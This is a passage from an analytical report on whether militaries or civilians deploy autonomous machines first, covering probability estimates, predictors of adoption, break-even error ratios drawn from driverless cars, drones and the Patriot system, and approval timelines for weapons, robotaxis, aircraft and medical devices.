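With seven military firsts in twelve cases, the rule gives 8/14, or 57 per cent. The standard deviation around that estimate is about 13 percentage points, so even a perfect list of twelve cases would leave the true share very uncertain. The choice of cases adds further uncertainty:

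| Cases counted | Military firsts | Probability that the military is first |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, landing credited to the Navy | 7 of 12 | 8/14 = 57% |
| All twelve, landing credited to the airlines | 6 of 12 | 7/14 = 50% |
| Twelve plus the Brimstone missile | 8 of 13 | 9/15 = 60% |
| Twelve plus lifts, train stops and reactor shutdown | 7 of 15 | 8/17 = 47% |
| Torpedo removed, missile and rocket defences merged | 4 of 9 | 5/11 = 45% |
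| Only functions with a counterpart, landing to the Navy | 2 of 4 | 3/6 = 50% |
| Only functions with a counterpart, landing to the airlines | 1 of 4 | 2/6 = 33% |

The third, fourth and fifth rows also credit landing to the Navy.

Brimstone is a British missile with a mode in which the operator assigns it an area and it searches there by itself for armoured vehicles, rejecting buses and cars by their radar image. SIPRI called it the only guided munition in service in 2017 that could select its own targets. It has a good claim to a place on the list, as do older civilian machines that few people think of as autonomous, such as lifts without attendants, devices that brake a train when it passes a red signal, and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Weapons draw more attention than lifts, so lists of autonomous machines probably overstate the military share.

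The fifth row deals with double counting. Phalanx, Aegis in automatic mode and the Soviet tank defence all shoot down incoming threats, so treating them as three independent cases counts one idea three times in the military's favour.

The last two rows count only functions that both settings had a use for: landing aircraft, moving people and goods over the ground, protecting a vehicle's occupants in a fraction of a second, and recovering an aircraft whose pilot has passed out. Civilians had driverless metros when, as Chatham House noted, people still steered most military ground robots remotely. Airbags also came before the Soviet tank defence. The military had the F-16's automatic recovery in 2014, while the nearest civilian equivalent, a system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot is incapacitated, won American approval in 2020. These rows exclude Phalanx and the Harpy because civilians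 don't shoot at missiles or radars, and medical devices because military hospitals mostly buy the same ones as everybody else.

Pairing the functions by who bears the risk would change the result again, because the F-16 system would then be compared with medical devices. The defibrillator entered service 29 years before the F-16 system, so civilians would come first in that pair. The military would then have come first in one pair of four, and the probability would fall to 33 per cent. If the airlines also got credit for landing, the military would have come first in none, and the probability would be 17 per cent.

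Laplace's rule also assumes that the military's share of firsts stays the same over time. The military has six of the nine firsts up to 1990, counting landing as a military first, but only one of the three after that. This decline would fit the movement of money and engineers into commercial companies, but adding the Brimstone missile makes the later count two of four, which halves the drop in the military's share.

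A reasonable starting probability that the military will deploy first is about 45 per cent. Most of the counts are close to one half, and those furthest from it favour civilian settings. The estimate assumes that some new function reaches authorised service, because a list of functions that succeeded can't show how often none does.

### What predicts early adoption

The twelve functions may have more in common with each other than the military ones have with other weapons. Machines may have taken them over early because people had too little time to react, because only a few kinds of thing could turn up and the machines' sensors could tell them apart, or because doing nothing could cause serious harm.

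A list of successes alone can't test this, because a condition present in every success might be just as common among failures. So the lower part of the next table lists five functions that their owners or makers had held back. The scoring is a matter of judgment.

| Function | Too little time | Bounded surroundings | Harm from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In service by 2019** | | | |
| Homing torpedo | No | Yes | No |
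| Automatic landing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Airbag | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet tank defence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless metro | No | Yes | No |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | No | Yes | No |
| F-16 dive recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin pump | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eye diagnosis | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Held back** | | | |
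| Sentry gun firing on people | No | No | No |
| Drone hunting ground vehicles | No | No | No |
| US tank defence, until 2018 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driving on public roads | No | No | No |
| Airliner avoiding another aircraft | No | Yes | Yes |

Bounded surroundings separate the groups best. Eleven of the 12 functions in service had them, as did one of the five held back. Too little time applied to seven of the 12 and one of the five, and harm from doing nothing applied to eight of the 12 and two of the five. Five of the functions in service met all three conditions, and none of those held back did.

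The sentry guns show how customers can refuse autonomy that a manufacturer is ready to sell. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot people without human help. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company says every customer uses that mode. These guns find people by their heat and movement and can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

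The United States, Germany and Britain all worked on loitering weapons that could hunt and attack vehicles by themselves, and cancelled every one. SIPRI lists cost, technical problems and unease about letting a weapon choose targets among the reasons. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. In the same period, Israel exported the Harpy to numerous countries. The Harpy has a much easier recognition problem because it homes in on radar signals, and civilians seldom emit signals like those of an air-defence battery.

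This reasoning risks being circular, because people may call surroundings bounded only after a machine has coped with them. Comparing the same machine in two places avoids this. The naval Phalanx can fire at boats as well as missiles, but its land version engages only incoming projectiles, and SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. The Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, also operated in much more crowded skies than those around a ship in mid-ocean.

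Time pressure is a weaker predictor than the debate about missile defence suggests. Airliners carry a system that warns of a possible collision 15 to 35 seconds ahead, and on most types the pilots still fly the escape manoeuvre because that is enough time. Insulin pumps and eye-diagnosis software, however, took over slow tasks. Blood glucose changes over many minutes, and diabetic eye disease develops over years. The problem was that the wearer was asleep or the clinic had no eye specialist. Similarly, a torpedo under water had no link to its crew. The lack of a competent person able to act at that moment explains more of these cases than the lack of time to react, but it doesn't explain the metro, where removing drivers mainly allowed operators to run more trains at lower cost.

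None of these conditions is military or civilian in itself, but they help explain which setting came first in each of the four pairs. Airlines may have come to rely on automatic landing first because a runway stays still while a carrier's deck moves. A metro tunnel is simpler than a battlefield, and a car crash is simpler to detect than a rocket flying past infantry. The F-16 needs only its own flight path and a map of the terrain to avoid the ground, whereas the civilian emergency system must choose an airport, check the weather and fuel, tell air traffic controllers what it is doing and then land. In all four pairs, the setting with the simpler version of the task went first, although four cases scored in hindsight are weak evidence.

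A land-based gun that shoots down drones without human approval is probably the strongest military candidate for the next new function under the three conditions, because there is little time to respond and doing nothing can be fatal. A drone that searches for soldiers meets none of the conditions well, except where jamming has cut off its operator.

These predictors fail for tank defences. The Soviet Union put Drozd into service in 1978, although its explosive charges could kill soldiers walking beside the tank. The United States had pioneered the technology but had still not fielded a system by 2017, and SIPRI lists the danger to civilians and friendly troops among the reasons. The United States ordered an Israeli system in 2018. Both armies faced fast anti-tank weapons and had equally little time to react, so the difference was probably due partly to how much harm to bystanders each would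 accept.

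## Estimating how much error each setting accepts

The opposite Soviet and American choices about tank defences could both be reasonable if the two armies weighed a lost tank against a dead bystander differently. To compare settings, a forecaster has to put such weights on a common scale.

### The break-even error ratio

Suppose that a task comes up many times and that either a person or a machine can do it. Let *h* be the chance that the person makes a serious mistake on one occasion, and *m* the machine's chance. A human mistake costs *H* and a machine mistake costs *M*. These can differ even when the physical damage is the same, because a machine's mistake may also bring a lost licence or more public anger. Keeping the person costs a further *K* each time, whether or not anything goes wrong. *K* covers wages, delay, attacks that fail because the radio link drops, and the danger to somebody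 who has to be present, minus whatever the machine costs to run. Delegating pays when

*m* × *M* < *h* × *H* + *K*.

Dividing both sides by *h* × *M* turns this into a limit on the machine's error rate as a multiple of the human one:

*m* / *h* < (1 + *c*) / *b*.

Here *b* is *M* / *H*, the weight given to a machine's mistake relative to a person's, and *c* is *K* / (*h* × *H*), the cost of keeping the person divided by the losses from the person's mistakes. The right-hand side is the break-even error ratio. If both kinds of mistake count the same and the person costs nothing to keep, the ratio is 1, and the machine only has to beat the person's error rate. If the only change is that a machine's mistake counts as four times as bad, the ratio falls to 0.25. If instead the only change is that keeping the person costs nine times as much as the person's mistakes, it rises to 10. An organisation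 that accepts an error-prone machine may therefore care little about the errors or have a very expensive human, and an outside observer can't tell which from that decision alone.

Cars give the clearest worked example. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, so the machine crashes 0.32 times as often. If keeping a human driver costs nothing, delegation is worthwhile as long as *b*, how many times as bad a machine's crash is as a person's, is below about 3.2. Given the statistical uncertainty in the crash rates, the limit could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4. For crashes that injure someone, the rates are 0.28 and 1.49, and the limit rises to about 5.3. Someone who thinks a machine's crash is five times as bad as a person's should reject the cars on the first measure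 and narrowly accept them on the second.

Setting the human's cost to zero is right for a pedestrian, who gains nothing when a taxi company stops paying drivers, but wrong for the company. Suppose, in round numbers, that a driver costs a dollar a mile and the average crash costs $50,000. Over a million miles, the company would pay $1 million in wages, and human drivers would cause about $200,000 in crash losses. Then *c* is about 5, and with *b* at 1 the company would gain from a car that crashed almost six times as often as a person. At Waymo's actual crash rate, *b* could reach almost 19 before the company would do better with human drivers. For the same car, the pedestrian's ratio is 1 and the company's is 6, and the regulator decides which one to use.

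In a jammed drone, the cost of the human can outweigh everything else. Suppose that pilots under jamming complete only 20 attacks in 100, while drones with terminal guidance complete 75, which is close to the figures that Steckler cites from Ukraine. Keeping the pilot in control to the end then costs 55 extra failed attacks per 100. Suppose also that with a pilot, two attacks in every 100 hit something they should not. The break-even ratio depends on how bad such a strike is, here measured in failed attacks:

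| Loss from one wrong strike | Loss from pilots' mistakes per 100 attacks | Break-even ratio if *b* = 1 | Wrong strikes the machine may make per 100 | Break-even ratio if *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The first row might describe a drone that hits an empty civilian lorry, and the last a drone that kills soldiers on its own side. The acceptable error rate differs fivefold between them, even though the drone and the jamming are the same. The result also depends on how well the best alternative that keeps the pilot works. If fibre-optic cables let pilots complete 60 attacks in 100, keeping the pilot leads to only 15 more failed attacks, and the ratio in the first row drops from 6.5 to 2.5.

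The rule adds up average losses, which suits expendable drones better than software that runs in a thousand places at once, where one fault can repeat everywhere before anyone notices. That risk is a sensible reason to set *b* above 1. Two of the Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised it, saying that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, but a systematic error could be catastrophic.

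### How much safer people want machines to be

Most of the evidence on *b* comes from cars. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, reports a survey of 499 residents of the Chinese city of Tianjin. Half rated different death rates for human-driven cars on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept", and the other half did the same for self-driving cars. The answers implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, a break-even ratio of 0.20 to 0.25. Waymo would miss that ratio on all crashes and meet it on injuries, but the survey asked about deaths, and Waymo's record is too short to judge those. It had no fatal crash in about 50 million driverless miles, a distance in which human drivers would have been involved in about one.

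The Tianjin answers probably overstate how much safety people insist on in practice, since most people travel by road despite the current risk. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars only if the death rate from them were 350 times lower than the world's current road death rate, or roughly one death a year for every two million people. If these respondents wanted self-driving cars to be only four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, they must have wanted human drivers to be some 70 to 90 times safer than they are now.

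Some of the demand for extra safety comes from how people rate their own driving rather than from prejudice against machines. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11 per cent of 1,745 Americans surveyed would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66 per cent. That answer implies that the respondent crashes 0.34 times as often as the average driver. Waymo's ratio of 0.32 is barely better, so even someone with no prejudice against machines could see almost nothing to gain.

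To isolate prejudice against machines, Shariff and colleagues asked half the sample about a human ride-hailing driver with a known safety record. People were more willing to ride with the human than with an equally safe machine, but the difference was clear only for drivers who avoided 75 or 90 per cent of accidents. Pedestrians and cyclists have no driving of their own to compare with a machine's. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than drivers did.

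Shariff and colleagues describe a 2017 estimate from the research organisation RAND that allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, made a similar argument in July 2026, telling Smart Cities Dive that people had expected the cars to be flawless while quietly accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. Both arguments in effect set *b* at 1. A regulator could adopt that value, but a taxi company can't make its passengers accept it.

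Hospital staff also expect more from machines, though by a smaller margin. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled colleagues in a Copenhagen radiology department after new software misread its first patient's knee X-ray. The 44 people in the analysis would accept mistakes in 11.3 per cent of knee reports from humans and 6.8 per cent from AI, a ratio of 0.60. In earlier tests, humans had been wrong on 10 to 14 per cent of such images and the software on 13 per cent, so the staff would accept roughly the existing human error rate but only about half the software's. The poll was small and concerned a condition that rarely endangers anyone, and Lenskjold and colleagues wondered whether slightly less accurate AI might still be worth using where radiologists are scarce.

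That question is about *c*, and it may explain a result in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*. Of the eye, skin and radiology specialists who answered, 64 per cent wanted AI that screens for disease to beat the average specialist, but 80 per cent wanted this of AI that only advises a specialist. They may have been stricter about the adviser, even though a doctor checks its work, because it saves no doctor's time and is useful only if it is accurate, whereas a screening machine can also relieve a shortage of doctors.

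### Weapons, cars and surgery in one survey

Few surveys have asked the same people about military and civilian machines. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports two that did, conducted in 2018 and 2020, each with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), with a midpoint of 2.5.

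| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |

Weapons came last both times, and respondents worried more about their danger to civilians than about the safety of any other technology. But in 2020, support for using autonomous weapons rose to 2.31 when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security, while willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle was 2.19. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but Americans seemed at least as ready to see an autonomous weapon used in a vital mission as to get into a driverless car. Going without the weapon does more harm when the stakes are higher, and respondents don't expect to be its victims.

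Horowitz and colleagues also found that more than 60 per cent of people who had used a ride-hailing app, and so had already let a stranger drive them, supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42 per cent of those who had never used one. Military service made no difference to support for autonomous weapons, although only about 110 people in each sample had served.

These figures are out of date, since hardly anyone in 2020 could hail a driverless taxi. More recent polling suggests that familiarity with AI has not made people willing to let it make final decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. The share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50 to 72 per cent in under two years. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision,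 on parole, a loan, a job, a college place or priority for a medical procedure. A human can make all of these decisions without much loss from delay, so *c* is small, and people might answer differently about a missile five seconds away.

Public opinion also predicts civilian deployment better than military deployment, because passengers can refuse a driverless taxi every day but voters rarely get a say on a particular weapon. Soldiers' attitudes probably matter more for military deployment.

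### Whether soldiers trust machines more

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, whom Horowitz and Kahn had tested in nine countries in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

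In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task. The two groups were almost equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. That measure doesn't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so it probably overstates the distrust.

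A larger share of cadets than of the public found AI exciting, but the cadets were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public reacted almost identically to both descriptions. Students looking at pictures for course credit may not behave like a crew under fire, and the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that military personnel are more careless than civilians about machine error.

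### Cruise in 2023 and Patriot in 2003

Reactions to real accidents seem to support a different conclusion. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company halted its driverless service across the country. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues name this as one of two crashes that were each enough to shut down a programme. In the other, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

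In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen. The Patriot's computers had misidentified each aircraft as an incoming missile. The US Army kept the Patriot in service, and it remains central to American air defence.

Cruise lost its business after injuring one person, while the army kept the Patriot after it killed three people on its own side. The difference in *c* explains much of this, so the contrast doesn't show that armies put a low value on *b*. Without the Patriot, troops would have had little protection from ballistic missiles, which no human gunner can hit unaided, whereas San Franciscans without Cruise could still take a taxi with a driver. The army also took the deaths seriously, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's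 operation had been too automatic and recommended giving crews more control.

The Cruise case also involved more than error, since California's regulator accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise, unlike Waymo, did not publish the mileage of its driverless cars, so outsiders could not compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The regulator could not have estimated *m* / *h* and had to judge a single accident. According to Teoh and colleagues, federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo in 2026 after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, but the company has kept expanding. The American military grounded the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drones for months after a series of accidents in 2020, Steckler notes. In both settings, then, tolerance for error can depend on the machine's record.

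### Who gets hurt

An army's tolerance for error depends on whom the error hurts, so "armies tolerate more error" is too broad a claim to use in a forecast. Two of Steckler's interviews illustrate this. A Ukrainian soldier told him that his side did not care at all about the risk that new technology might fail at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A defence official told him that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat.

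Both men were at war and had reason to want better machines. The soldier was talking about cheap drones, most of which a pilot still steers. When one fails, his side usually loses a few hundred dollars and misses a target. If the warship's software failed during a missile attack, the captain could lose his ship and everyone aboard. Steckler makes the same distinction between cheap systems that people operate and fully autonomous ones, for which the stakes are higher and the tolerance for error is lower. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even as autonomous technology became more available because, he says, humans still outperform the machines.

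It is harder to estimate how much harm to civilians an army will accept from errors in a war zone, because those civilians have little power over the people who decide. An injured pedestrian can sue a taxi company, and her neighbours can lobby the city to ban it, but a family in another country can seldom do either to an army. The rules of war, commanders' consciences, journalists and allies all give armies reasons to avoid harming civilians, but armies differ more in how much weight they give this harm than in how much they value their own soldiers' lives.

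In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The captain kept his command, and the United States later paid compensation to the victims' families. Because the mistake was human, the case is not direct evidence of tolerance for machine error, but it does indicate how lightly a navy may be punished for killing foreign civilians, which is the loss that *H* and *M* are supposed to measure.

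An army usually counts harm to enemy soldiers as success, so it may not record that harm as an error unless the soldiers were already wounded or surrendering. A drone that attacks the wrong enemy trench wastes a munition. The first place an army accepts an autonomous drone that hunts people could therefore be a stretch of front where the army is confident there are no civilians or friendly troops.

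When a gun shoots down drones near its own side's aircraft, both kinds of failure kill people on its own side. Suppose 1,000 objects approach a besieged base and 500 are hostile drones. If a person must approve each shot, 20 drones get through that an automatic gun would have stopped, and the crew mistakenly fires on one friendly aircraft. If each failure kills one person and *b* is 1, the break-even ratio is (1 + 20) / 1, or 21. At an airfield at home, where one object in 1,000 is hostile, waiting for approval lets through only 0.04 drones per 1,000 objects. The crew makes two mistakes instead of one because there are twice as many friendly aircraft. The ratio falls to 1.02, so the automatic gun has to be about as good as the crew.

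Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war operated amid far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles.

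## Measuring the time from prototype to authorised use

An automatic gun that outperforms its crew cannot help defend a base until the military has bought it, tested it and authorised the crew to switch it on. Approval times seem to differ enormously between military and civilian systems. In the United States, a major weapons programme now takes about 12 years to deliver something usable, while the medical regulator decided on an automated insulin pump in under four months. Much of this gap arises because the two periods are measured from different starting points.

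### How a US weapon gets approved

A weapon normally passes through six stages, which often overlap. A service, such as the Army or Navy, first writes a requirement describing what the weapon must do. The service then needs money for it. The services draft each budget more than a year before the fiscal year starts, so an idea that comes up in spring 2026 would normally get its first funds in October 2027 at the earliest. Congress often fails to pass the budget by October and passes a stopgap funding bill instead, which generally forbids new programmes.

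After a service signs a contract, the manufacturer runs its own trials. Ordinary troops then use the weapon in operational tests under realistic combat conditions, as US law requires. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. Fielding begins when the first unit receives the weapon. Its soldiers must then learn to use it, which takes at least a year for operators of the Army's larger drones and three weeks on a new Army course for small lethal drones.

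Most autonomous weapons face an additional check under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive. Senior officials review them before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile or drone attacks from these reviews. A supervised gun that shoots down drones around a base could therefore skip reviews that a drone that searches for soldiers to attack would have to pass.

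### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to military AI into eight barriers. The civilian equivalents in the table are not his.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler | Closest civilian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object recognition works about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Driverless cars still struggle in some weather |
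| Cultural inertia | The Army stuck with an ageing drone as a helicopter's partner until 2025 | Leading heart specialists opposed the implanted defibrillator |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one drone | Hospital purchasing committees |
| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring a drone it no longer wanted | Cities and unions that oppose robotaxis |
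| Industrial challenges | Limits on Chinese parts make American military drones far more expensive | Shortages of chips and batteries |
| Testing and evaluation | The MQ-8C helicopter drone needed six years of trials and further development | Certification by a regulator |
| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Hospitals have to retrain staff for a new device |
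| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | None that is close |

Purchasing rules, congressional funding and limits on the use of force are the barriers most specific to the military. Alphabet could decide to fund Waymo's driverless taxi through years of losses, without a military service writing a requirement or Congress voting the money. The military's rules on force still apply after a weapon has entered service, and Steckler notes that rules of engagement for autonomous systems do not yet exist.

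Civilians also face the remaining barriers, though often in a milder form. US Marines once deceived an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes, but robotaxis rarely face that kind of deliberate deception. A hospital that buys a new pump has to change some routines, while an army that buys thousands of drones may need new units and career paths. Adoption-capacity theory predicts delay when a technology requires such large organisational changes.

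The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones shows how culture and integration slow adoption. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that paired Apache attack helicopters with drones raised its mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to its brigade commander. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the programme continued until 2025. The Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

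Steckler's list is a good guide to where delays arise, but it rests on interviews, published cases and his own service, and he doesn't estimate how many months each barrier adds. The barriers also overlap, so a forecaster can't add up their delays to get an approval time, and cases with recorded dates are more useful for estimating it.

### Four American programmes

The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that flies from ships to look for targets. After an urgent request from commanders in 2011, the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. It then fielded only a limited number, spent several years on upgrades and decided in 2024 to give it up.

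THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, took even longer. The Army awarded the contract in 1992 and tests began in 1995, but the system did not enter service until 2008. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that years of failed tests had resulted from rushed development and poor quality control. Rushing the early stages may therefore have delayed the programme.

The Replicator Initiative tried to avoid such delays. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, existing attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The initiative had no budget of its own, so it depended on the military services' money and contracts, and a committee from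 the services chose the drones.

The same department moved quickly with LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The money came from a programme set up in 2022 to speed promising technologies into service. SpektreWorks had also copied a proven design, the Iranian Shahed. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates entered before launch, so a copy can work without software that recognises targets.

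LUCAS is well known because it succeeded, so it probably makes fast purchasing look more common than it is. It and the other drones here also relied mainly on people to choose their targets. Their dates measure how long the military takes to buy and approve a machine, and one that decides for itself whether to attack would probably take longer.

### The official average

Major Pentagon weapons programmes now take an average of just over 12 years from start to first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The 43 programmes that had delivered a usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, and another 17 that had yet to do so expected to take 149 months. GAO thinks the average will rise because several programmes have postponed tests and reviews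 without moving their delivery dates.

A weapon reaches "first usable capability" when at least some units have it and can operate and maintain it, which is close to authorised service. But the 12-year average includes submarines, satellites and nuclear missiles, which take much longer to build than a drone, so a forecaster should treat it as a rough upper bound for autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which aims to finish prototyping or fielding within five years. It suits technology that already works. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were mature at the outset, reached full production within five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the route between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology. Of the eight such programmes still on the route, seven still had immature technology. A drone with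 a reliable airframe but unproven target recognition would also start with immature technology.

GAO argues that commercial companies avoid much of this delay by developing products in short cycles and investing more only as each version succeeds. The Pentagon's November 2025 reforms are meant to bring its purchasing closer to that model. The Pentagon has also abolished its formal system for reviewing requirements and put single executives in charge of whole groups of weapons. These changes could shorten approval times, but Steckler notes that the F-35 fighter has had a single joint office since 2001 and has still faced more than a decade of delays.

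### The cuts to weapons testing

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to give an independent view of whether weapons work. He argued that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", according to *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. CBS News reports that, by law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval.

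The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures cited in a letter from members of Congress published in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

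Oversight of the faster route was already limited. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid realistic testing. A new autonomous drone would probably take the same route.

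Nobody has yet measured whether the cuts speed up approvals. GAO found that they streamlined some processes, but they also left staff without access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The services still run their own tests, so the time saved may be small. The effect on reliability could matter more. If the Pentagon clears a weapon with a hidden fault, an accident could ground it later, or troops might refuse to use it. A forecaster might therefore shorten the expected approval time slightly and raise the estimated probability that the military withdraws a newly approved system.

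The cuts may also make forecasts harder to check. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July 2026. Those reports are one of the few places where outsiders can learn whether a weapon passed its tests.

### Driverless cars in California

A company that wants to run a robotaxi service in California needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying the car. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers, first for free and later for a fare.

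Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, received a California permit to test with safety drivers in September 2014. The state had no rules for testing without a driver until April 2018, and that October Waymo became the first company to get a driverless testing permit. It gained permission to offer free driverless rides in November 2022 and to charge for them across San Francisco in August 2023. The last step took about eight months from application to decision. The whole sequence took almost nine years, including the time the state spent writing rules and Waymo spent improving its cars.

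Arizona required much less than California. Waymo got a state permit to operate a ride service there in January 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. A forecaster predicting the first civilian approval should therefore look at the most permissive state with suitable streets, not the average one.

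Cruise moved through California's system faster than Waymo. It received a driverless testing permit in October 2020 and permission to charge fares 20 months later, in June 2022. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after the dragging accident. Waymo took almost five years to complete the same steps and is still operating. Two companies are too few to show that slower approval produces safer service, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the earliest permit will last.

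### Aircraft and medical devices

To certify a new aircraft, a company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which safety rules apply. The company then proves, by analysis and by ground and flight tests, that the design meets them, and the FAA issues a type certificate. The factory, each aircraft and any commercial operator need separate approvals. The FAA usually estimates five to nine years for a new type.

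Drones fit this system poorly because many of the rules assume a pilot on board. Matternet, a company whose small drone carries medical samples between hospitals, applied for a type certificate in 2018. The FAA had to propose special criteria, based largely on proof that the drone could fly for many hours without crashing, and granted the certificate in September 2022. The process took four years, which is short for an aircraft but long for a drone that carries about two kilograms.

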